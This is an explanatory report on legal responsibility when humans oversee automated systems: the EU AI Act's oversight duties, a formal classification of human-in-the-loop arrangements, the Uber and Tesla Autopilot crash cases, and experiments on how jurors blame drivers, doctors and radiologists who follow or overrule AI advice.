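The EU's AI Act sets rules for human review that apply before any harm occurs. They cover "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, credit scoring and public services. The Commission estimated that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would be high-risk.

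Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The reviewer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and for some systems to August 2028.

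Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names automation bias only in the developer's duties, although the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. The developer controls the screen and the instructions, which also affect how readily people defer to a system. But a clear warning in the benefit software would achieve little if the administrator allowed five minutes a file.

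They propose reading the deployer's duty to provide training and support as including a duty to address automation bias. They call this reading plausible, but no court has yet adopted it. They also worry that developers will treat their own duty as a requirement to display a notice, which they consider insufficient because Article 14 demands effective oversight.

A developer anxious to comply might also err in the other direction, by designing software that encourages reviewers to reject its output too often. The resulting errors would harm the deployer and some of the people being assessed.

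A breach would be hard to prove. A single wrong approval rarely shows automation bias, since the caseworker might have made the same mistake unaided. Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would be an expert's opinion on the conditions of the review, based on records such as decision timestamps. A log showing forty approvals in ten minutes would be stronger evidence than testimony about one of them.

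People sometimes disagree about what the reviewer should have decided. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a hiring tool invites three of ten female applicants and four of ten male applicants to interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, below the developer's fairness threshold of 80%. A reviewer might still judge the process fair, and the threshold does not determine whether the result is lawful under European discrimination law. It would be hard to show that the reviewer deferred too much to the software if the right answer was in dispute.

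Complying with the AI Act would not necessarily satisfy Article 22. Laux and Ruschemeier read SCHUFA to mean that a decision is solely automated if the automated output decisively shaped it, even if the person who signed had real power to change it. That reading goes somewhat beyond the judgment, because the court did not discuss the powers of the lender's staff. If they are right, decisions signed by a well-trained caseworker with full authority could still count as solely automated because she nearly always follows the software.

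The Act also gives developers a new incentive to cite human review. They can classify some systems as lower risk themselves, for example because the system is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can over-rely on a system meant only to support them. Systems that profile people do not qualify for the exemption, however, so the benefit software probably would not.

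### Three kinds of human in the loop

All these tests depend on how much a reviewer can influence the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) defines that influence mathematically. It uses the idea of an oracle machine, a computer that can pause to question an outside source, in this case the human reviewer, and then continue with the answer. A question counts as "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. Stopping the machine does not count as an output.

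Suppose *x* is the claimant's file and *h* stands for the caseworker's judgment, which turns any question she receives into an answer. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements:

- In trivial monitoring, the software asks no real questions. The output is *g(x)*, which depends on the file alone, or nothing if the caseworker stops the process.
- In endpoint action, the software asks one real question and her answer is the result. The output is *h(r(x))*, where *r(x)* is the material the software has prepared for her.
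- In involved interaction, the software asks a question, uses her answer to work out the next one, and continues in this way with no limit fixed in advance.

Their everyday example is a route planner. It might offer a driver one route to accept or ignore, offer several to choose from, or ask about the purpose of the trip and then suggest taking the train.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that European and British law is mainly meant to rule out trivial monitoring and doesn't specify what should replace it. They would require at least endpoint action and preferably involved interaction, which gives the reviewer more chances to spot a problem before the result is final. They present SCHUFA as trivial monitoring disguised as endpoint action because, they say, the lender's reviewer considered only the score. The CJEU made no finding on this, so the case supports their point less directly than they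 suggest.

"Trivial" describes computation and can mislead when applied to safety. A caseworker who can only block a recommendation is a trivial monitor under their definition, but blocking it would have kept the woman's payments going. They acknowledge that the power to stop the process may be crucial to safety.

The classification also describes only what an arrangement allows the human to do. A caseworker with full power to rewrite the decision formally has an endpoint role, even if she has no time to read the file. Chiodo and colleagues accept that showing a human is in the loop is much easier than showing how much she contributes. A system might even prompt her to answer a serious question and then not use the answer.

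Besides the three types, they list five sources of failure in human review: the AI, the workflow, the interface, the person, and outside pressures such as badly designed laws. One of their examples, which involved no AI, is the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris. The alarm message did not give the fire's exact location. The employee who received it was on his third day in the job and working unsupervised. He sent a guard, who climbed to the attic of the wrong building, and then he rang his manager, who did not answer. More than 30 minutes passed between the first alert and the call to the fire brigade. The employee had the decisive role, but other people had chosen the message, the training and the procedure.

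In this classification, the arrangement that gives a reviewer the most control can also be the one in which fault is hardest to assign. When she makes one choice at the end, a court can see fairly easily what she contributed. She has more influence when she and the software exchange dozens of questions and answers. But her answers change what the software asks next, and its questions change how she sees the case, so even a complete log may not show whose contribution caused the harm.

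Chiodo and colleagues are wary of making the reviewer solely liable under any of the three arrangements, unless she acted maliciously or with serious negligence. Like the UK taskforce's drafters, they suggest that courts might borrow from the English mesothelioma cases, where judges once made each employer pay in proportion to the worker's exposure to asbestos while employed there. Parliament soon restored full liability for mesothelioma itself. The analogy is hard to apply because a court can measure asbestos exposure in years of employment but has no such unit for a long exchange between a person and a program.

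### A checklist for a real decision

The laws and guidance differ in wording and consequences, but similar evidence matters under each of them. No single factor is decisive, and some carry more weight in one system than another. For the caseworker, these factors suggest the following questions.

| Factor | Suggests a real decision | Suggests a rubber stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She can change the result herself | She can only confirm it |
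| Timing | She reviews the file before payments stop | She reviews it only after an appeal |
| Information | She can see the medical evidence | She sees only the recommendation |
| Competence | She knows the software's limits and common errors | She has learned only which buttons to press |
| Workload | She has time to read the file | Her targets make reading it impossible |
| Freedom to disagree | Managers accept reasoned overrides | Overrides count against her |
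| Assessment | She weighs the evidence and can explain why she agreed | She routinely follows the software |
| Coverage | She considers every claimant's case | She checks a sample |
| Records | The log shows what she read and changed | The log shows only her approval |

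## Who is at fault when a supervising driver fails to intervene?

Under data protection law, it matters whether a person really took part in a decision. A driver supervising an automated car makes no decision until something goes wrong, and then has seconds to act. If she does nothing, a court has to judge her failure to act, sometimes using video that shows where she was looking. One supervising driver has been convicted of a crime over a crash, and in another crash case a jury split the fault between the driver and the developer.

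The driver's duties depend on the type of system. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call this level 2 on a scale from 0 to 5. At level 3, the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. From level 4 upwards, the car needs no supervision, at least within set limits such as a mapped part of a city. Test cars fit the scale badly because a car intended to drive alone may still need a supervising driver during development.

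### The death of Elaine Herzberg

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted its own experimental driving system to a Volvo SUV, so it was both the developer and the deployer. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was the reviewer.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was approaching at 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from more than 100 metres away. It tracked her until the crash but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to the preliminary findings summarised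 in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* (Wamsley, 2019), the system classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle.

By the time the system determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed its braking to handle. The system was also designed not to use emergency braking to soften an unavoidable crash, and relied on the operator instead. The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber deactivated both while its system was driving. Investigators said Uber disabled emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior", according to Meyer (2019), in *Uber Cleared Over Arizona Pedestrian’s Self-Driving Car Death*. Uber also did not design the system to alert the operator when she needed to intervene.

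Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for much of the approach. She looked up about one second before the impact, when the car was less than 20 metres from Herzberg, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was then travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience as factors.

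The investigators also blamed Uber's "inadequate safety culture" for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a failure to deal with automation complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. They called the operator's long distraction a typical effect of that complacency. The other contributing factors they listed were that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, possibly with her judgement impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transport department had supervised the testing too loosely.

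Fortune (2019) reported that Uber's testing unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Less than five months before the crash, the company had cut from two operators per car to one. A second person could have watched the road, or noticed that Vasquez wasn't watching it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

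Both the operator and the company look like causes under the "but for" test. Herzberg would probably have lived if either Vasquez had been watching or the car had run the later software. But the NTSB does not decide legal fault, and a federal statute bars its reports from evidence in lawsuits for damages, so anyone suing Uber would have had to prove the same failings by other means.

### Charges against the operator, none against Uber

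No civil court divided the fault between Uber and Vasquez, because Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash. The family also sued the city of Tempe, arguing that a brick path across the landscaping had invited people to cross there. The city later removed the path.

Criminal responsibility took longer to resolve. Tempe's county passed the case to prosecutors in Yavapai County because of a potential conflict of interest. In March 2019, the Yavapai prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation. They recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the decision did not exonerate Uber and revealed little about how the law would treat developers in future. Prosecutors could still have charged individual managers or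 employees.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver of an autonomous Uber, with negligent homicide, a felony. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and that the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Under the plea, the conviction could be reduced to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

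Vasquez's lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation and argued that Uber should share the blame. He said a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

The two sides also disagreed about her phones. The authorities said she was streaming a television show, *The Voice*. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, while she was looking at a work phone on her knee showing a messaging program used by Uber staff. The NTSB attributed the distraction to her personal phone. If her lawyers were right, Uber's own messages had distracted her from supervising its car. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between these accounts.

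Vasquez fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone only in part, because she had working controls and probably enough time to use them. The caseworker in the benefits example had no such chance, because the screen never showed the medical report. But a company that expects operators to lose attention, and removes the second operator and the backup brakes, has also been careless. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez. Uber compensated the family through a settlement, without any public finding about the company's share of the fault.

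### A jury divides the fault

Drivers who supervise Tesla's cars are its customers, not its employees, so a crash involves a reviewer (the driver) and a developer (Tesla) but no separate deployer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured.

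After McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, they continued their case against Tesla, which blamed McGee alone. The same defence had worked in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. *Benavides v. Tesla* was different because the victims were bystanders.

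Florida courts use two tests to decide whether a product is defective. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in any reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably unsafe. In both tests, courts judge the product by the technology available when the company made it.

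The claimants said the car should have had three features, as U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out in arguing against them:

- geofencing, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on that stretch of road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

They also argued that Tesla had given inadequate warnings and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged too much trust. McGee's testimony supported the last point. "I trusted the technology too much," he said (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*). He had believed the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. Tesla's lawyer answered that the company told drivers to keep their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and that McGee had made matters worse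 by speeding.

The Chamber, a business federation that supports Tesla's appeal, stresses that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It says no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. It argues that the jury punished Tesla for adding one safety feature but not several more. It also says that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary threats and be hit from behind.

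That argument fits the third proposed feature better than the other two. Geofencing and driver monitoring would have limited the use of Autopilot, and a car without Autopilot would not need them. Causation is the harder question. The missing limits mattered a great deal if McGee searched for his phone only because he thought the car would stop, but switching Autopilot off on that road would have changed nothing if he would have searched for it in any car. His testimony suggests that he was relying on the car to stop, although he had a reason to share the blame.

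Tesla's warnings did not settle who was at fault either. The legal scholar Avery explains in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* that, under a leading American summary of product law, a reasonable safer design is preferable to a warning that leaves significant risk. The same passage acknowledges that users may be inattentive. Avery also sees a practical difficulty for manufacturers, because people buy driver assistance to make driving less tiring, and a system that constantly requires their full attention loses much of its purpose.

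In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It awarded about $129 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages. According to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, $59 million of the compensatory award was for Benavides Leon's parents, which leaves about $70 million for Angulo.

| Award, in $ millions | Total | McGee's share (67%) | Tesla's share (33%) |
|---|---|---|---|
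| Benavides Leon's family | 59.0 | 39.5 | 19.5 |
| Angulo | 70.0 | 46.9 | 23.1 |
| All compensatory damages | 129.0 | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Punitive damages | 200.0 | none | 200.0 |
| Total | 329.0 | 86.4 | 242.6 |

News reports gave the verdict as either $329 million or $243 million. The larger figure, used by the legal news service Law360, includes McGee's share, while the smaller one is what Tesla owes. Because McGee had settled, the claimants could not use this verdict to collect his $86.4 million. Under joint and several liability, Tesla could have been liable for all $129 million in compensatory damages.

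It made a large difference that the victims were bystanders. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, a driver who had injured himself and sued Tesla would have recovered nothing in most states with the same 67% share of the fault. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes have been the drivers. A developer can therefore owe large damages when a defect harms a stranger, but little or nothing when the same defect harms an inattentive customer.

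### The evidence about the car

A developer often holds the best evidence of what its system did, and this affected the Tesla trial. Tesla told the claimants that certain crash data did not exist, but an independent researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge penalised the company for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Tesla had called its failure to hand over the data earlier a mistake, and it also argued that the dispute had unfairly prejudiced the jury.

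Without data from the car, a jury has only the driver's word about what the system did, and the driver has usually admitted some fault already. Missing data therefore tends to shift blame to the driver, much as it did in the old autopilot lawsuits, where the evidence seldom survived the crash. When data was recovered, it helped the claimants reconstruct the moments before the impact.

### The appeal

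Tesla asked the trial judge, Beth Bloom, to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had offered no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) still listed the case as pending in the summer of 2026.

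On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or at least reduce them to three times the "net" compensatory damages. They argue that excessive awards deter innovation that benefits society. The Chamber makes the same argument and warns that manufacturers will leave out new safety technology for fear of unpredictable verdicts.

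Florida law generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, so the limit on the jury's $200 million punitive award against Tesla depends on which compensatory figure the court uses. If the court uses the full $129 million, the limit is $387 million and the award stands. If it uses only Tesla's $42.6 million share, the limit is about $128 million, which would reduce the award by about $72 million. In its motion, Tesla (2025) argued for the smaller figure and added that the US Constitution allows punitive damages no larger than Tesla's share of compensatory damages.

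| Possible outcome, in $ millions | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200.0 | 242.6 |
| Three times Tesla's share | 42.6 | 127.7 | 170.3 |
| Equal to Tesla's share | 42.6 | 42.6 | 85.1 |
| No punitive damages | 42.6 | 0 | 42.6 |
| Judgment for Tesla | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the states' reading, the driver's share of fault reduces both Tesla's compensatory damages and the limit on its punitive damages. Moving one percentage point of fault from Tesla to McGee would cut the compensatory damages by $1.29 million and lower the punitive limit by $3.87 million. Punitive damages are supposed to punish the company's own conduct, which would be equally bad whether McGee was 60% or 70% to blame. The argument for the states' reading is that punishment should be in some proportion to the harm the defendant has to pay for.

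Tesla may also benefit from a Florida ruling on another crash. In February 2025 a state appeals court refused to let the estate of Jeremy Banner seek punitive damages from the company. Judge Kuntz (2025) wrote for the court that the estate had not shown the level of negligence that such damages require. Federal courts apply Florida law to Florida claims, so the Eleventh Circuit will have to consider how far that reasoning extends. The *Banner* ruling came before any trial, whereas the *Benavides* jury had heard evidence about Tesla's marketing, earlier crashes and handling of data.

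Florida's legislature could change the rules for later cases. A 2026 bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages only in narrow circumstances. It died in committee in March, but its sponsor can file it again.

### Cases that end before a verdict

Before the Miami trial, Tesla refused the claimants' offer to settle for $60 million. The verdict cost it about four times as much. Tesla has since settled other cases just before trial.

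One lawsuit concerned Genesis Mendoza Martinez, who died in February 2023 when his Tesla Model S hit a fire truck on a California motorway at about 70 mph. His brother, in the passenger seat, was seriously injured. Autopilot had been on for roughly 12 minutes. Tesla blamed the driver for ignoring warnings in the manual and the car. According to the lawsuit, Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had misrepresented what Autopilot could do, and the driver had believed the car would drive itself.

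The judge called the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" and allowed claims based on Musk's statements to proceed, including his statement that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver. Tesla settled in September 2026 on confidential terms, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*. That June, it had settled another case over a pedestrian's death involving its more advanced Full Self-Driving feature, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026).

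Misrepresentation is a useful claim against a developer that blames the driver, because the claimant can argue that the company's statements caused the driver's inattention. In an ordinary negligence case, that inattention reduces the developer's share of the liability. The ruling allowed a jury to hear the misrepresentation claim against Tesla but did not establish that Tesla had misled anyone.

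Settlements compensate victims at developers' expense but give later courts little to rely on. When the terms are confidential, outsiders cannot tell how much weight each side gave the driver's fault. The 67/33 split in *Benavides* is therefore one jury's finding about one crash and a poor guide to the average case.

### Whom people blame

Experiments are another way to estimate how jurors might divide fault. Avery asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service to read 16 accident reports involving partly self-driving cars. In every report, the AI had told the human driver to take over before the accident. Avery varied how recently the driver had practised driving, how difficult the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"), with 50 meaning equal fault.

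The average answer was 12.5. Every report averaged below 28, even though many suggested that the AI or the handover was to blame. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias", after a player who drops the ball when a teammate hands it over.

People might have thought it odd to blame software, so Avery repeated the experiment with two new groups of 30. One group chose between the driver and the AI's developers, and the average was again about 12.5. The other chose between the driver and the company that created the AI, and the average rose only to 15.4.

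Another 35 participants each read one report and answered questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of causation. Their answers barely differed from one term to another, so they mostly did not distinguish, as lawyers do, between causing an accident and being liable for it. They also tended to agree that the driver's behaviour superseded any negligence by the AI or its makers, with an average rating of 66 out of 100. Jurors like these would be receptive to a developer's argument that the driver broke the chain of causation.

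Another of Avery's experiments involved an algorithm that helped a judge make a racially biased bail decision. Participants again put most of the fault on the person who received the machine's output. When one human handed over to another, participants divided the fault equally between them. They blamed an actor more when they thought it was more capable of moral judgement, which may explain why they blamed machines less. Teaching people about the problems of handovers appeared to partly correct this bias in assigning blame.

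*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) examined shared control rather than handovers. Participants judged hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian, in cars where one driver, human or machine, operated the car and another could intervene. When only one of the two made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was human or machine. When both made errors, they blamed the machine less. The Tempe and Key Largo crashes both involved errors by the human and the machine.

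Avery's groups were small and answered online, without hearing witnesses or receiving a judge's instructions. The introduction to the car experiments described the AI as proven in testing and on the road, which may have biased participants in its favour. On the scale, assigning more fault to one party meant assigning less to the other, so participants could not report that both had behaved very badly.

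The cars in these experiments also differ from the ones in the two fatal crashes. Avery says the Uber car handed control to Vasquez at the last second, but Uber had not designed it to alert her. McGee was already pressing the accelerator. A supervisor who gets no request to take over might attract less blame than one who gets a request and fails to act, or more if jurors think she should have been watching all along.

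The *Benavides* jury gave Tesla a third of the fault, which is more than Avery's averages suggest. The jurors had seen evidence about the car's design and marketing, and McGee was not a defendant at trial. Perhaps detailed evidence about the developer can overcome the first impulse to blame the driver. If so, the impulse matters most in the many disputes that end before anyone sees that evidence, because insurers and lawyers set settlement offers by predicting what a jury would do.

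### Cars that need no supervisor

A manufacturer can't use the driver's inattention as a defence when the car doesn't need a driver to pay attention. Avery finds broad agreement among legal scholars that manufacturers will be liable for crashes of fully autonomous cars under product liability law. The claimant would still have to prove a defect, which could be difficult if a child ran into the road or unusual light interfered with the cameras.

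Scholars disagree about what should count as a defect. Mark Geistfeld treats a whole fleet as one driver because every car runs the same operating system. He would require testing to show that autonomous cars are at least twice as safe as conventional ones before they are sold. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin object that a design can be safer than its rivals and still be unsafe. They would pay injured people from a fund financed by manufacturers, whether or not the car was defective. Sophia Duffy and Jamie Patrick Hopkins hold a minority view and would make the car's owner liable regardless of fault.

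Avery notes that some companies tried to skip partly automated cars and build fully autonomous ones directly. That would take the inattentive supervisor, whom developers have most often blamed, out of the car.

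## Is a doctor liable for following or for overruling medical AI?

A doctor who uses medical AI has to choose between the software's advice and her own opinion, and a patient can sue her over either choice. The patient's lawyer will say she should have known better if she follows bad advice, and will show the jury the correct answer that was on her screen if she overrules good advice. If one choice carries more legal risk than the other, doctors have a reason to avoid it even when it is better for the patient.

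### How courts judge a doctor

Malpractice claims usually depend on whether the doctor met the standard of care, so a doctor can be wrong without being negligent. American courts traditionally based that standard on custom, meaning the skill and knowledge that doctors normally have. Some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done, which lets a jury find that a common practice was careless. Most states also tend to protect a doctor who uses a method accepted by a respectable minority of the profession.

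Countries differ in who applies the standard. In the United States, a lay jury usually weighs the testimony of experts hired by each side. German judges routinely appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case. To predict verdicts on medical AI, researchers have therefore surveyed ordinary Americans and German doctors.

### The four combinations

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies these rules to a doctor who receives advice from software. The software recommends standard or non-standard care, and the doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation. The table shows what traditional malpractice law implies if the patient is then harmed.

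| | Doctor accepts | Doctor rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends standard care | Patient gets standard care; liability unlikely | Patient gets non-standard care; liability likely |
| AI recommends non-standard care | Patient gets non-standard care; liability likely | Patient gets standard care; liability unlikely |

In this table, the doctor's risk depends only on the treatment she gives, whatever the software advises. Price and colleagues therefore warned that doctors might use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, according to MedTech Dive. Patients would then lose the software's benefit where it improves on normal practice. Gerke repeated the concern in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law*, saying doctors may be discouraged from relying on a correct recommendation that departs from the standard of care.

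Price and colleagues also expected the law to change as AI became more common. Following AI advice might become part of the standard of care, which would protect doctors who accepted an unusual recommendation. Doctors might eventually be liable for rejecting a correct one. The respectable-minority rule would slow that last change, because it protects doctors who keep to older methods that some of their colleagues still use.

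### What potential jurors think

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested the prediction on about 2,000 American adults in March 2020. The analysis covered the 1,356 who were eligible and passed comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an approved AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system advised either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and in every version the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

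*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The public answered in 2023 and the doctors in 2023 and 2024. Participants imagined deciding a lawsuit, the public as jurors and the doctors as medical experts. They rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, and a higher rating means a lower risk of liability for the doctor.

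| Advice and response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Non-standard, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The article prints the German doctors' rating for accepting non-standard advice as 60.07, which is impossible on a seven-point scale. Its other statistics fit 6.07.)

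In 2020, accepting non-standard advice scored slightly higher than rejecting it. It would have scored much lower if the traditional analysis described how jurors think. In 2023, the American ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which Tacconelli and colleagues found to be statistically equivalent. They also found equivalence in both German groups.

"Equivalent" here means that any difference was probably smaller than half a standard deviation, a limit the researchers set in advance. For the American group, that limit is about 0.8 points, which is generous because they treat a smaller gap, the 0.71 points between accepting and rejecting standard advice, as meaningful. The estimated range is more informative. It runs from 0.1 points in favour of rejecting non-standard advice to 0.36 points in favour of accepting it, so any penalty for following the software was small.

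The gap for standard advice mixes two effects, because a doctor who rejected that advice gave five times the usual dose and so departed from both the software and normal practice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of rejecting the software's advice. In 2020, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the software had recommended it and 4.55 if it had recommended the higher dose, a difference of 1.22 points. The next table repeats that calculation for each group.

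| Points lost by acting against the AI | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor gave the standard dose | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Doctor gave the non-standard dose | 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

People judged a doctor more harshly for acting against the software, although the results for German adults (0.07) and German doctors (0.24) were too small to distinguish from zero. The public judged her more harshly for this even when she gave standard care, the treatment that malpractice law traditionally protects. Standard care still helped her, but the software's advice also affected how she was judged.

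The American penalty for acting against the software's advice fell by about two-thirds between the two surveys. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the legal incentive to accept AI advice would grow as its use spread. Two surveys with slightly different questions can't establish a trend, but so far they don't support that prediction.

German doctors were more lenient than the public in both countries. They rated accepting non-standard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice, which suggests that a German doctor who followed the software could expect the court-appointed expert to be sympathetic. But the participating doctors worked at four university hospitals and may have had less specialist and courtroom experience than these experts.

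These ratings show which decisions participants judged more harshly, but they don't measure how often a doctor would lose a lawsuit. Every average in the later surveys was above 4, the middle of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards finding the doctor reasonable even when the patient was harmed.

### Missing what the software found

Radiologists face a different problem, because a scan usually has a right answer and the software may have found it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* describes a 2025 study in which Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people whether a radiologist had met the duty of care. In one case the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain, and in the other a cancerous abnormality in the chest. Some participants read that no AI was involved. Others read that an AI system had flagged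 the abnormality or had missed it too, and some of these also learned how often the system was wrong.

The figures below, from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, show the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
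| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI flagged the brain bleed that the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI. If the AI also missed the bleed, this did not significantly help the radiologist unless participants learned that the system rarely missed anything. When participants were told about the AI's false alarms, overruling a correct flag no longer hurt the radiologist in the brain-bleed case, but it hurt only slightly less in the cancer case. The researchers suggested that the severity of the two outcomes might explain the difference.

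Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI gets everything right and that error rates correct this assumption. But the rates are easy to misread because they depend on how common the condition is. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 scans show a brain bleed. A program that never flags anything would miss all 10, so 1% of the scans it clears would be abnormal. A program that finds all 10 bleeds but also raises 10 false alarms would be wrong in half of its flags. The error rates that helped the radiologist could therefore describe a useless program that missed the bleed or an excellent one that found it. A fair trial would need an expert to explain this to the jury.

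In March 2026 the same research group reported that blame also depends on whether the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI had flagged the scan and the radiologist had found no bleeding. The patient then received a drug that breaks up blood clots and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other the radiologist read it both before and after.

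The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist read the images once, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) when the radiologist read them twice. The radiologist's mistake and the patient's injury were the same in both versions. In the earlier experiment, a similar share (56.3%) sided with the patient when no AI was involved, so reading twice may remove most of the added liability risk from overruling the AI. That comparison is tentative because it combines two separate experiments.

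The experiment cannot show whether participants were impressed by the second reading or by the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. The difference matters in practice because writing down a first impression takes less time than reading a scan twice. According to AJMC (2026), the researchers also do not know whether a double reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality.

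### Does liability encourage deference?

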